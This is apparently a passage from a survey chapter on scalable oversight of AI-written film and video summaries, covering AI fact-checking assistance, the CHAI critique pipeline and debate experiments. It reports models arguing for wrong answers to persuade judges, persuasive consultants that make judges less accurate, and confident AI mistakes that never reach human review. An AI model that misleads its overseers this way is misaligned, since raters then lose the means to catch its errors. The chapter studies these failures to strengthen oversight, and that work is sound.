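For video, it helps to separate the claims raters can check with a transcript alone from those that need the picture or the sound. The examples below come from an imaginary film.

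| Claim | Evidence the rater needs |
|---|---|
| The heroine tells her sister that she is leaving. | The transcript, if it names the speakers |
| She burns the letter. | The picture, including an earlier shot that identifies the letter |
| She lies to her sister about the letter. | The transcript for her words and the picture for what she did |
| Her sister sounds relieved. | The soundtrack, because a transcript records words but not tone |
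| She never opens the letter. | The picture throughout the film |

The second claim needs two timestamps, one for the fire and one for the earlier shot. The third is easy to misjudge from the transcript alone, because a convincing lie reads like a true statement.

Models often make errors about what happens on screen. For *VidOmni-Bench*, five people checked each sentence in descriptions that five models wrote of 500 videos, which lasted from four seconds to 90 minutes. Even for the most accurate model, Gemini 3 Flash, an average of 24% of the sentences in a description were false. A substantial share of the errors concerned actions, their order and how often they occurred. A transcript can sometimes establish the order of two conversations, but it rarely shows how many times someone opens a drawer.

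A rater with limited time could check claims about speech against the transcript and claims about visible events against the cited clips. Someone who has seen the whole film would check claims that something never happens and list the important facts for judging coverage. One such viewer could serve many comparisons, because the same list applies to every summary of that film.

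## AI assistance for the human rater

An AI assistant could do much of the slow work of searching a film for the scene that confirms or refutes a claim. It would do this in advance and report what it found, and the rater would still decide which summary is better. But a rater who can't check the summary may not be able to check the assistant either, so a developer needs to know what raters do when the assistant is wrong, as well as how much it helps them when it is right.

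### What an assistant can show

The summary in the earlier example claims that the heroine burned the letter. She says so in minute 40, but minute 85 shows that she didn't. An assistant could present this error in five forms.

| Form | Example | What the rater can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Links to minutes 40 and 85 | Watch both scenes and decide |
| Reasoning | "She still has the letter in minute 85, so she can't have burned it." | Check whether the conclusion follows |
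| Verdict | "This claim is false." | Accept or reject it |
| Confidence | "80% sure" | Decide how carefully to check |
| Critique | "The summary reports her lie as fact and leaves out the piano." | Look for the named faults |

Evidence takes the most time to use, because the rater has to examine it. A verdict is quick to read but gives the rater nothing to check, so they can only decide whether to trust it. A confidence score is useful if well calibrated, meaning that verdicts given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. A critique can point out an omission, which a claim-by-claim check can't do, but it can also describe a fault that doesn't exist.

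### The first experiments

Bowman and colleagues, whose participants had five minutes to answer questions about a long story, also tested a simple form of assistance. Participants could question a chatbot in any way they liked before answering. The design is called sandwiching, after a 2021 proposal by Cotra. Researchers choose a task on which a model does better than the participants but worse than experts, and the participants try to get reliable answers out of the model without expert help. Experts then judge the results, though this experiment used existing answer keys instead.

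Participants using the chatbot scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than they had without it. This result is encouraging, but it includes only four people per task, each answering 100 questions.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed these conversations and found a less impressive explanation for part of the gain. On the exam questions, participants were less likely to be right if they had exchanged more than one round of messages with the chatbot. Many may have answered when they knew the answer and copied the chatbot when they didn't. That strategy can do better than either the person or the model alone without anyone spotting a mistake, but it stops working once the model can answer every question the person can. The pattern isn't proof, because harder questions may also have led to longer conversations.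 The strategy also doesn't explain the gain on the story questions, which nobody could have answered from general knowledge.

A second line of work began with OpenAI's *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, also from 2022, in which language models wrote critiques of summaries and answers to help people judge them. Bowman and colleagues describe the larger plan behind such work, in which people supervise one model with the help of critiques written by a second, and supervise the second in the same way. They cite the OpenAI study as earlier evidence that language models could help people with difficult tasks.

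### Evidence compared with verdicts

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested the forms of assistance separately and compared them. The Google DeepMind study used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini had given to real users. Raters judged whether each sentence was factually accurate, and they could search the web. Three trained fact-checkers had already labelled every sentence, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

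The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, that the researchers had trained for fact-checking. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the most common verdict. They took the share of valid runs that gave that verdict as the assistant's confidence.

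On its own, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for paid online raters without assistance. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time. The researchers focused on these sentences because people could still contribute there. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked unassisted, and each of the others saw a different selection from the assistant's output.

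| What raters saw | Accuracy where the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy where it was wrong | Accuracy on all 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row and the AI's 60.5% accuracy on the sentences. It is not a published figure.

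Raters who saw the AI's verdicts and reasoning did much better than they would have alone when the AI was right, but much worse when it was wrong, because they over-relied on it. Raters who saw only search results and quotations improved by eight points where the AI was right and did no worse where it was wrong. Only this form of assistance raised overall accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Search results without selected quotations made little difference (68.7%), so the benefit seems to have come from the selection.

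A verdict shown with a confidence score also caused over-reliance. A bare verdict did not clearly do so, although the result was close to the significance threshold. A verdict with reasons did more harm than one without, even though reasons give the rater something to check. Presumably a well-organised explanation makes a wrong verdict more convincing, much as the assertive tone described earlier hid factual errors.

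Evidence may help raters less when it is misleading, such as a genuine clip of the heroine saying that she burned the letter. Jain and colleagues' results don't show whether this happens, because the sentences were sorted by whether the final verdict was right, and an assistant can draw the wrong conclusion from good quotations.

Raters relied too much on the AI's output even though they saw warnings in several places on the screen that it could be misleading and were instructed to be critical of it. In a separate test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. The bonus raised unassisted raters' accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%, but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still relied on them too much.

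Assistance also became less useful as raters gained experience. In a later round with the same pool of people, unassisted raters got 74.1% of the 280 sentences right, up from 67.3%. Evidence no longer produced a significant gain, and the full output, including confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. So a developer who tests an assistant on new raters can't assume it will still help them once they have practised.

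### How a better average can hide more missed errors

The average depends on how often the AI is right. Let a be the share of items on which it is right, R the raters' accuracy on those items and W their accuracy on the rest. Then

average accuracy = a · R + (1 − a) · W

In the DeepMind study, showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 86% when the AI was right but lowered it from 61.5% to about 45% when the AI was wrong. Average accuracy improves whenever the AI is right more than about 53% of the time. If the AI were right 90% of the time and the accuracies above still held, the average would rise from about 70% to 82%. A developer who looked only at the average would see the improvement but miss that raters were catching fewer of the AI's mistakes.

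Majority voting widens the gap, as in the earlier film example. With five independent raters, 61.5% accuracy rises to about 71%, and 45% falls to about 41%. Raters who use the same assistant also see the same wrong verdicts, so training could reinforce the assistant's recurring mistakes even while the labels' average accuracy looked excellent.

Two other studies found that assistance helped raters little on the items the AI got wrong. In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four difficult questions each, about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants answered alone, then questioned a chatbot they knew was usually right, and then answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the chatbot's initial answer was right on exactly three of the four questions each person received.

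Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but copying the chatbot's initial answer every time would have given 75%. They correctly answered only 72 of the 192 questions that the chatbot had initially got wrong, or 37.5%, compared with about 82% of those it had got right. In 20 of those 72, the chatbot itself switched to the right answer during the conversation, so participants hadn't caught the mistake themselves. In 40, participants got the chatbot to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or did both. Such questioning can work, but it would fail against a model whose mistakes are consistent with one another. Showing people arguments for both answers, as in the debates covered in the next section, helped where the chatbot was wrong.

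The second experiment gave people much more time and access to outside evidence. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. All of them saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, which was right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of things to look up for checking the answer, written by the same model. Those with the list got 73% right and those without it 74%, so the list didn't help. After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

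Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, could explain why this result differs from the DeepMind result, where evidence was the best form of assistance. The DeepMind raters saw the evidence without a verdict, whereas the freelancers saw the answer and its justification before they began searching. A rater who has read that the heroine burned the letter may play minute 40, hear her say so and stop looking. However, the questions and participants also differed.

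One remedy from earlier research, cited by Jain and colleagues, is to have people decide before they see the AI's advice. Recchia's participants stated an initial opinion, but many still followed the AI's mistakes. They had little to base that opinion on, since their unaided accuracy in the first experiment was barely above chance. A rater who hasn't seen the film is in the same position, so it would make more sense to show the relevant clips first, record the rater's judgment and only then reveal the assistant's verdict.

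Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried another way to weaken the effect of a verdict. They tested participants on general knowledge, fact-checking, long texts and detecting deception. On the items where GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was least confident, they showed participants the two answers it ranked most likely, with a short explanation of each.

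On 122 such items, human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points where the model's answer was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second gain was not statistically significant. About two thirds of the improvement came from the minority of items the model answered correctly. Unlike the full output in the DeepMind study, this assistance didn't reduce accuracy where the model was wrong, but the sample is too small to show whether it helped there.

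Participants tended to fix on the first suggestion and dismiss the second, even when the second was right. Suggestions were most useful when they reduced a long text to one specific idea to check. On tedious tasks, people used a wrong suggestion as a shortcut instead of checking it. The last two observations apply to film summaries, where a good suggestion would save a lot of viewing and checking is tedious.

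The same study tested a method in which the model split each question into smaller ones and asked people only about those it was unsure of. This raised accuracy on questions about long stories by 25 points, but only 0.5% of the smaller questions went to people, so the improvement probably came from the model working through the parts itself. The method didn't help with conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. For a conversation about gardening, for example, the model produced questions about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. Someone who checks a film summary this way should make sure that the smaller questions include the one they most need answered.

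### Sending uncertain items to people

A developer can also let the AI label the items it is confident about and send people only the rest. The gain in accuracy over using the AI alone is the share of items sent to people multiplied by how much more accurate people are than the AI on those items. Jain and colleagues sent raters the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, which made up 14.6% of the total. The majority vote of unassisted raters was right on 71.3% of these, and the AI was right on 60.5%. The combined accuracy on all sentences was therefore 89.3%, about 1.6 points higher than the AI's alone.

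When raters saw search results and quotations, their majority vote was 84.5% accurate on these sentences, and combined accuracy rose to 91.3%. Practice may explain some of that increase, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In the final round, combined accuracy was 90.3% with experienced raters working alone and 90.5% with those who saw the evidence. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the result, which may have made the result look slightly better.

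This method depends on the AI being unsure when it is wrong. In the study by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini alone was right 68.9% of the time, and sending uncertain items to people raised this to 69.3%. The study was far too small to show that a gain this slight was real. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the items, and the model's confidence poorly predicted which items those were, doing no better than chance on the deception tasks. The participants were not experts, who might have added more on specialised questions.

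Under this arrangement, the AI's confident mistakes never reach a person. The DeepMind figures imply that the AI mislabelled about 236 of the 1,918 sentences. About 111 of those were sent to raters, so nobody would have reviewed the other 125 or so, more than half. A film assistant that overlooks the piano scene may have no reason to doubt that the letter burned. Xu and colleagues also warn that an AI overseer may share blind spots with the model it is checking, so both could overlook the same scene. A developer could estimate how often confident verdicts are wrong by having people who have seen the whole film check a random sample of them.

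### People who critique a model's draft

In these experiments, an AI helped a person to judge. Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, gave the model the writing and the person the critique. Their system, CHAI, produces detailed descriptions of short video clips in five steps:

1. A trained person labels visual features that are easy to miss, such as camera shake, a change of focus or the size of the shot. The guidelines define about 200 of these "primitives".
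2. A model drafts a description from the video and the labels.
3. A trained person watches the clip and writes a critique that explains what is wrong or missing and how to fix it.
4. The model revises the description according to the critique.
5. The person checks the new version and changes the critique until the description is fully accurate.

One draft described a diver in mid-air with bent legs and his back to the camera. The critique pointed out that his legs stay straight, that he turns to face the camera before entering the water, and that the clip continues after the splash and shows him underwater. The revision corrected the description of his legs and added the turn and the underwater footage.

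The order of these steps may protect people from adopting the model's mistakes, because someone records important features before the model writes anything, so the draft doesn't decide everything that people look for. A second expert also reviews the work. Annotators earn a bonus if the reviewer finds no mistakes, and reviewers earn more for valid corrections. In the DeepMind study, a bonus for overall accuracy didn't stop over-reliance, but a reward for each correction gives people a more direct reason to look for mistakes. Cen and colleagues didn't test these safeguards separately.

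Writing captions of this quality takes a lot of training. More than 600 people with experience in areas such as film-making or motion design applied, and about 20 became caption writers. A new annotator typically needed one and a half to three months of paid training. The researchers consider this the main obstacle to expanding the dataset beyond its roughly 4,000 clips.

The clips lasted about six seconds on average. Describing even a five-second clip can take more than ten minutes, because several people may move at once while the camera also moves. With CHAI, describing a clip took about 15 minutes and produced around 405 words across five aspects: subjects, scene, motion, spatial arrangement and camera. About 95% of the descriptions needed only one round of critique and revision. Spatial arrangement took the longest, partly because models confuse a person's left with the left side of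 the frame.

In the user study, the team's best annotators rated at least 20 randomly sampled descriptions from each source on a scale of 1 to 5. Descriptions by untrained online workers averaged 3.2, the model's drafts 3.9 and the final CHAI versions 5.0. The perfect score is unsurprising because experts from the same group had already revised the CHAI versions until they found nothing left to correct, though outside viewers might have found more to fix.

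The online workers also took about 15 minutes per clip but wrote only about 110 words, so CHAI produced far more text in the same time. However, the workers had neither the training nor the detailed guidelines, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from working with a model. Having the same experts write descriptions from scratch would be a better comparison.

### How the quality of critiques affects training

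Each CHAI description comes with a draft, a critique and a corrected version. Cen and colleagues used these to train Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, to write descriptions, write critiques and tell corrected versions from drafts. They then damaged the critiques in controlled ways and repeated the training. In one version they inserted a false point or replaced a true one, and in another they deleted a necessary correction. In a third they kept the complaint but removed the fix, so "the man is wearing black, not white" became "the man is not wearing white".

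The table shows BLEU-4 and pairwise accuracy. BLEU-4 measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many short word sequences a description shares with the team's reference description. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the trained model scored the corrected version above the draft.

| Critiques used for training | Description score (BLEU-4) | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| By Gemini 2.5 Pro, without seeing the video | 10.9 | 44.5% |
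| By Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the video | 12.7 | 62.0% |
| By experts, with a false point added | 12.1 | 47.1% |
| By experts, with a correction removed | 12.5 | 56.6% |
| By experts, with the fixes removed | 13.4 | 67.2% |
| By experts, before the second review | 14.8 | 73.1% |
| By experts, after the second review | 18.2 | 89.8% |

A false point did the most damage of the three changes, leaving the trained model no better than chance at choosing between versions. The second review raised pairwise accuracy by almost 17 points, so even trained experts had left mistakes that mattered. The Gemini 2.5 Pro result is a reason not to replace expert critics with a model just because it can process the video, though newer models may write better critiques.

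Cen and colleagues also found that 47% of the critiques of summaries and 49% of the critiques of answers to questions in OpenAI's self-critiquing study didn't explain how to fix the problem. One of these critiques was "Describe him more". In a later dataset of critiques of answers about videos, the figure was 90%. Annotators in both projects only had to criticise an output, whereas a CHAI annotator immediately sees whether the critique leads to a correct revision.

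Qwen3-VL scored 18.2 on BLEU-4 when its training included the critiques and comparisons, compared with 12.0 when the researchers trained it only to write the corrected descriptions.

The same trained model far outscored Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger Google model that scored 5.1. This comparison favours the trained model, because it had learned from thousands of descriptions in the same style as the references. Gemini could describe a clip correctly in other words and still score badly. In the team's check, BLEU-4 agreed with human ratings on 95.4% of pairs, but the pairs included descriptions that the researchers had deliberately made wrong in every detail, which are easy to rank. When GPT-4o compared the descriptions with the references, the trained model again led, by 24.1 to 8.2. That test also used the team's references and guidelines, so it can't show which model describes clips more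 accurately for viewers.

The trained model scored 89.8% on pairwise accuracy, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.9%. Gemini could give only a yes or no for each description, so it could not rank two versions that got the same answer, whereas the trained model gave a finer score. The result still suggests that a modest amount of expert work can turn a small model into a useful judge of short clips, at least for the kinds of mistakes found in draft descriptions.

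### From six-second clips to a feature film

A 90-minute film contains 900 six-second stretches. At 15 minutes each, a rater would need 225 hours to describe them all. A film summary needs little detail about camera movement or the exact position of people in the frame, but describing only the other three aspects would still take about 120 hours. The full description would run to roughly 365,000 words, about four times the length of an average book in the FABLES study, so a rater could not use it as a substitute for watching the film.

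CHAI also avoids the problem of raters seeing only part of the material, because its critics can watch the whole clip as often as they like. It shows that trained people can correct a model's account of something they have seen in full, but not that they could correct a summary of a film they haven't watched. A six-second clip also can't settle a claim that depends on scenes far apart.

The method could still help with the scenes a summary depends on. If a summary cites a clip for each claim, a trained rater could write a critique such as "she burns the envelope and keeps the letter", giving the developer a correction as well as a label. A model trained on CHAI's data could also write more detailed clip descriptions for the bottom of the video tree discussed earlier. Finding omissions would still require someone who has watched the film or an assistant that searches all of it, such as the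 systems discussed in a later section that choose video moments for annotators.

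## Debate before a judge who has not seen the source

A rater who relies on one AI assistant has to find its mistakes alone, while debate gives that job to a second model. Two models that know the source defend opposite answers to a question, and a judge who doesn't know the source follows the exchange and decides which answer is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models this way and rewarding the debater that wins.

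Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A debater who says that the heroine burned the letter may sound convincing, but the opponent only has to play the scene in which she takes it out of the piano. If debaters who lie usually lose in this way, a model trained to win debates should learn to tell the truth.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge can question it but hears no opponent. In most of these experiments, the consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which the rater can't tell true outputs from false ones and the model argues for both.

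### How a short debate can cover a long film

Debaters can narrow a dispute down to one point that the judge can check, so they don't need to go through the whole source. Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers, and the same method works for events in a film. Suppose one debater says that the heroine opens a drawer six times, when the true number is five. The opponent asks for separate counts for the two halves of the film. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong. The opponent picks a half with a wrong count, and the first debater has to split it again. After nine splits of a 90-minute film, they disagree about a stretch of less than 11 seconds, which the judge can watch.

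Debate could also help with claims that something never happens, which a rater can otherwise confirm only by watching the whole film. If a summary says that the heroine never opens the letter, the opponent can refute this with a single clip of her opening it. When an opponent who knows the film and wants to win can't produce one, the judge has some reason to believe the claim. If the summary invents a scene, its defender has to produce the clip and can't, because the scene isn't in the film.

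Irving and colleagues also make a more general argument from complexity theory. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and most researchers believe it is much larger than NP. A judge who can make only quick checks can settle problems in NP if one model supplies the solution. With two perfect debaters and enough turns, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy, since real debaters overlook things and real judges misunderstand arguments.

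### Recognising a digit from a few pixels

The 2018 paper's one experiment used images of handwritten digits. The researchers first trained a model judge to recognise a digit from four or six random pixels of its ink. In the debates, two players saw the whole image and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal to the judge. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one.

| Pixels revealed | Accuracy with random pixels | Accuracy with debate, liar can switch digits | Accuracy with debate, liar commits to one digit |
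|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

The best-known results are in the last column, but they aren't directly comparable with the first. With random pixels the judge chose among ten digits, whereas in these debates it only had to say which of two fitted better. To make up for this, an image counted as a win for the honest player only if that player beat all nine possible lies. The middle column is a closer comparison, because the judge again chose among ten digits and any wrong choice counted as a win for the liar. In that column, debate raised accuracy by 15 points with six pixels and 11.5 with four.

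The players could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them. Irving and colleagues consider this restriction essential, and point out that a debate about a coin toss is useless if nobody shows the coin. The dishonest player was most successful when passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The rules allowed players to reveal only ink, so the honest player couldn't show the blank space where an 8 would have had another stroke.

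### Debates about stories

Later experiments used natural language and mostly drew on QuALITY, the dataset of questions about long stories. The debaters read the story and could quote from it. The first two studies found no benefit.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer to a question about a story, and to support it with up to three short quotations. Online workers then had 90 seconds with the story to choose between the two answers. They did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the quotations, and adding the arguments didn't help.

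The writers in the earlier study had not seen each other's arguments, so *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments. Judges now had five minutes for each decision. They were right 74.8% of the time with the quotations alone and 72.2% when they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that was not statistically significant.

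Michael and colleagues then hid the story from the judges completely. Most of their debaters came from a university debate team. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software marked as genuine. Judges could ask questions and decided when to stop. The judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and an average debate revealed 3.5% of the story. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy.

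Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from model debaters. They had the newer GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and selected the one most likely to persuade a judge. The debates lasted three rounds, and software again checked the quotations.

| Study | Judges | Debaters | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
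|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | People with five minutes to consult the story | People | 74.8% (with quotations) | not tested | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues | People without the story | People | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | People without the story | GPT-4 | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | People without the story | GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
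| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo without the story | GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

### Why the results differ

According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Michael and colleagues offered three explanations for why they found a benefit from debate and Parrish and colleagues didn't. The debates in Michael and colleagues' study could run longer, and the judges could ask questions but could not read the story at all.

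Judges' ability to ask questions probably wasn't the reason, since Khan and colleagues' human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could intervene. The length of the debate may matter for human judges. In a quarter of the debates that Michael's judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. But model judges in later experiments did about as well with one round as with three. Access to the story is the most convincing of the three explanations, because a judge who can search the story for five minutes has less need for a debater to find the evidence.

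The studies also measured different things. In Parrish's study, judges who saw no arguments still saw quotations chosen by both sides, so the comparison measures only what the arguments added. Khan's unaided judges saw neither quotations nor arguments. When Khan and colleagues tested them separately, a model judge did best with quotations alone and worst with arguments alone. This fits the fact-checking experiment in the previous section, where evidence without a verdict also worked best. Much of the benefit of debate may therefore come from having two opponents search the source for evidence.

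The result with GPT-4 was poor because GPT-4 was not a skilled debater. It quoted about a third as much per round as the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repetition. It was also bad at defending wrong answers. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges were still right 87% of the time if the consultant was GPT-4, but only 60% of the time if it was a person.

Consultancy becomes less reliable when the consultant is a better liar, and Khan and colleagues found the same trend among models. When they selected more persuasive arguments, judges became less accurate in consultancies and more accurate in debates. The consultancy result resembles the earlier RLHF experiment, in which training made wrong answers harder to catch. The debate result supports the original claim about lying, at least for questions that a few quotations can settle, but it might not hold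 for long and complicated arguments. The self-play paper describes earlier work in which dishonest debaters built chains of argument that their honest opponents couldn't refute briefly.

### When the judge can see the source

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested whether these results apply more widely. They used nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four models as judges. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. Every judge except the weakest was more accurate after a debate than when answering unaided, although all the judges did better still when they read the article themselves. In the other tasks, such as mathematics and logic, the judge had the same information as the debaters, and debate had little or no advantage over answering unaided.

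Debate works best when the judge cannot see the article. This is disappointing for the goal of supervising models that reason better than people, and Kenton and colleagues call the hidden article an artificial limit on the judge. But raters of film summaries really do face this limit, so the setting in which debate works best is also the closest to theirs.

Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose which answer to defend, which is more realistic than assigning one at random. With the article available, the consultant chose correctly 88% of the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would score 88% without catching any mistakes. In these tasks, judges were more accurate overall with a consultant than with a debate but caught far fewer of the model's wrong choices, a pattern also seen with the AI assistants.

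### Debate as a source of training labels

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate as a way of labelling outputs for training. One copy of a model proposed a solution, and a second copy, acting as critic, could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then labelled the solution right or wrong. Neither copy had to defend an answer it believed was false. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued for its own solution without a critic.

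The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The researchers averaged the judge's F1 scores for recognising right solutions and for recognising wrong ones, so a judge that accepted everything would score badly. They also examined how often judges that reached a correct verdict had done their own checking, such as tracing an example through the program.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from adding a critic | Judge's own checking, without and with a critic |
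|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

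In the three successful pairings, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. For training, accepting fewer wrong solutions is more useful than rejecting fewer correct ones, because accepting a wrong solution rewards the mistake.

According to Elasky and colleagues, success requires a critic that is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and a judge that checks what the critic says. Neither condition was met in the last two pairings, where the critics were no better than their judges and the judges largely summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it. With only five pairings, this explanation is plausible but not firmly established.

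The gain also depended on how well the judge did alone. The first pairing's gain fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions, and to 3.3 with the original instructions and a judge as large as the critic. Both drops occurred mainly because the judge was better at assessing solutions on its own. A rater who hasn't watched the film can assess very little alone, so a critic who has watched it should have a lot to add.

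Such results depend heavily on the answer key. In an earlier experiment by the same team, on another set of programming problems, judges wrongly accepted 90% of failing solutions after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. The researchers attribute this to errors in the problem descriptions and tests, and they eventually corrected 768 of the 1,140 problems. A test of debates about films would likewise need answers from people who had watched the films carefully.

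Elasky and colleagues measured the quality of labels but did not train a model on them. The self-play paper trained debaters to win, and this training made judges more accurate, but it doesn't necessarily make a model better at summarising.

### Debates about pictures

Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, used debaters that could see an image and a judge that could not. Four small models answered questions about pictures, diagrams and mathematics problems, and two of them debated whenever their answers differed, each defending its own. The judge, a larger text-only model, read two rounds of arguments and each debater's description of the image.

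On the disputed questions, the weakest debater, Molmo-O, was right 30.7% of the time by itself. The judge was right 46.5% of the time in consultancies with Molmo-O and 59.3% of the time in its debates. The strongest debater, Qwen2.5-VL, was right 55.0% of the time by itself, and the judge was right 59.9% of the time in its consultancies and 60.5% in its debates. Adding an opponent therefore raised the judge's accuracy by 12.8 percentage points with the weakest model but only 0.6 points with the strongest.

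Some of the improvement may also come from the judge's own reasoning, since many of the questions required mathematics or specialist knowledge as well as seeing the image. The judge could not check any part of the image and saw only what the debaters wrote about it. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater can invent a different story.

Adhikari and Lapata trained models on the judge's explanations and report improvements on kinds of tasks that were not in the training data. Kenton and colleagues also included questions about images, but their judge could see the images too, and debate was not significantly better than answering directly.

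No published experiment appears to have tested debate about a long video before a judge who hasn't watched it. *Is Your Video Language Model a Reliable Judge?* (2025) uses the word "debate" for a different procedure, in which several models are given a reference answer and discuss an answer about a video until they agree on a score.

### What a debate about a film would need

In a debate about a film, the nearest equivalent of a verified quotation is a clip that the software cuts from the film at the times a debater gives, so the judge knows the footage is genuine. If the debate revealed the same 3.5% of the source as Michael's debates about stories, the judge would watch just over three minutes of a 90-minute film. The judge might have to watch more, because a clip often needs the scenes around it to make sense.

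A genuine clip can still mislead, like the one from minute 40 in which the heroine says she has burned the letter. Debate has an advantage over ordinary citations because the opponent can counter it with a clip from minute 85. The opponent should also be able to extend a clip, in case the next few seconds reveal that the scene was a dream.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, propose a way to limit misleading selection with only one model. The rater accepts a claim only after enough checks, each with a known chance of exposing a falsehood. To review a conference schedule, for example, the rater might pick a requirement at random and compare it with the records. This works poorly for a brief event in a film. If the piano scene fills one of the film's 540 ten-second segments, a rater who watches 50 segments at random has about a 9% chance of seeing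 it. An opponent who knows the film can go straight to the scene.

The opponent can only point out a scene it has noticed. In 46% of the debates that Michael's judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. Khan and colleagues likewise found that the most common cause of error was a weak case for the right answer, usually because of badly chosen quotations. Video would probably make this worse, since models often make errors about what happens on screen. Two copies of one model may also overlook the same scene. If debates are held only when the models disagree, as in Adhikari and Lapata's design, the judge won't see a debate about a mistake that both models make.

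Comparing two summaries is also harder than choosing between two answers, because each QuALITY question had one right answer but two summaries can both contain mistakes. Suppose summary A gets the colour of a coat wrong and summary B invents a murder. Each debater can prove that the other's summary contains a falsehood, so a judge who votes against anyone caught in one cannot choose. The judge has to weigh the errors, which is easy here but difficult when one summary leaves out a scene whose importance depends on the ending.

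Debating one claim at a time would be simpler. Debaters could handle disputes about coverage similarly, with one of them playing an omitted scene and a later scene that shows why it matters. The judge would still have little basis for deciding whether a summary gives each part of the film the right amount of space.

A developer could also use the proposer and critic from Elasky's study. The critic would name the worst error in a summary and cite a clip. A single critique worked as well as a longer exchange in that study, but the judge could see the whole problem and check the critic's objection, which a judge who hasn't seen the film can't do. If a summary correctly says that the heroine hid the letter, a critic could play minute 40 as proof that she burned it. Unless the summary's defender had a turn to play minute 85, the judge would probably reject a true claim.

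## Preference pairs whose order is known by construction

A debate ends with a judge's decision, which may be wrong. Developers can rank two answers without a judge by controlling what the model sees before it answers. They ask it about a video twice, once with the footage that contains the answer and once without, and record the answer given with the footage as preferred because it had better evidence.

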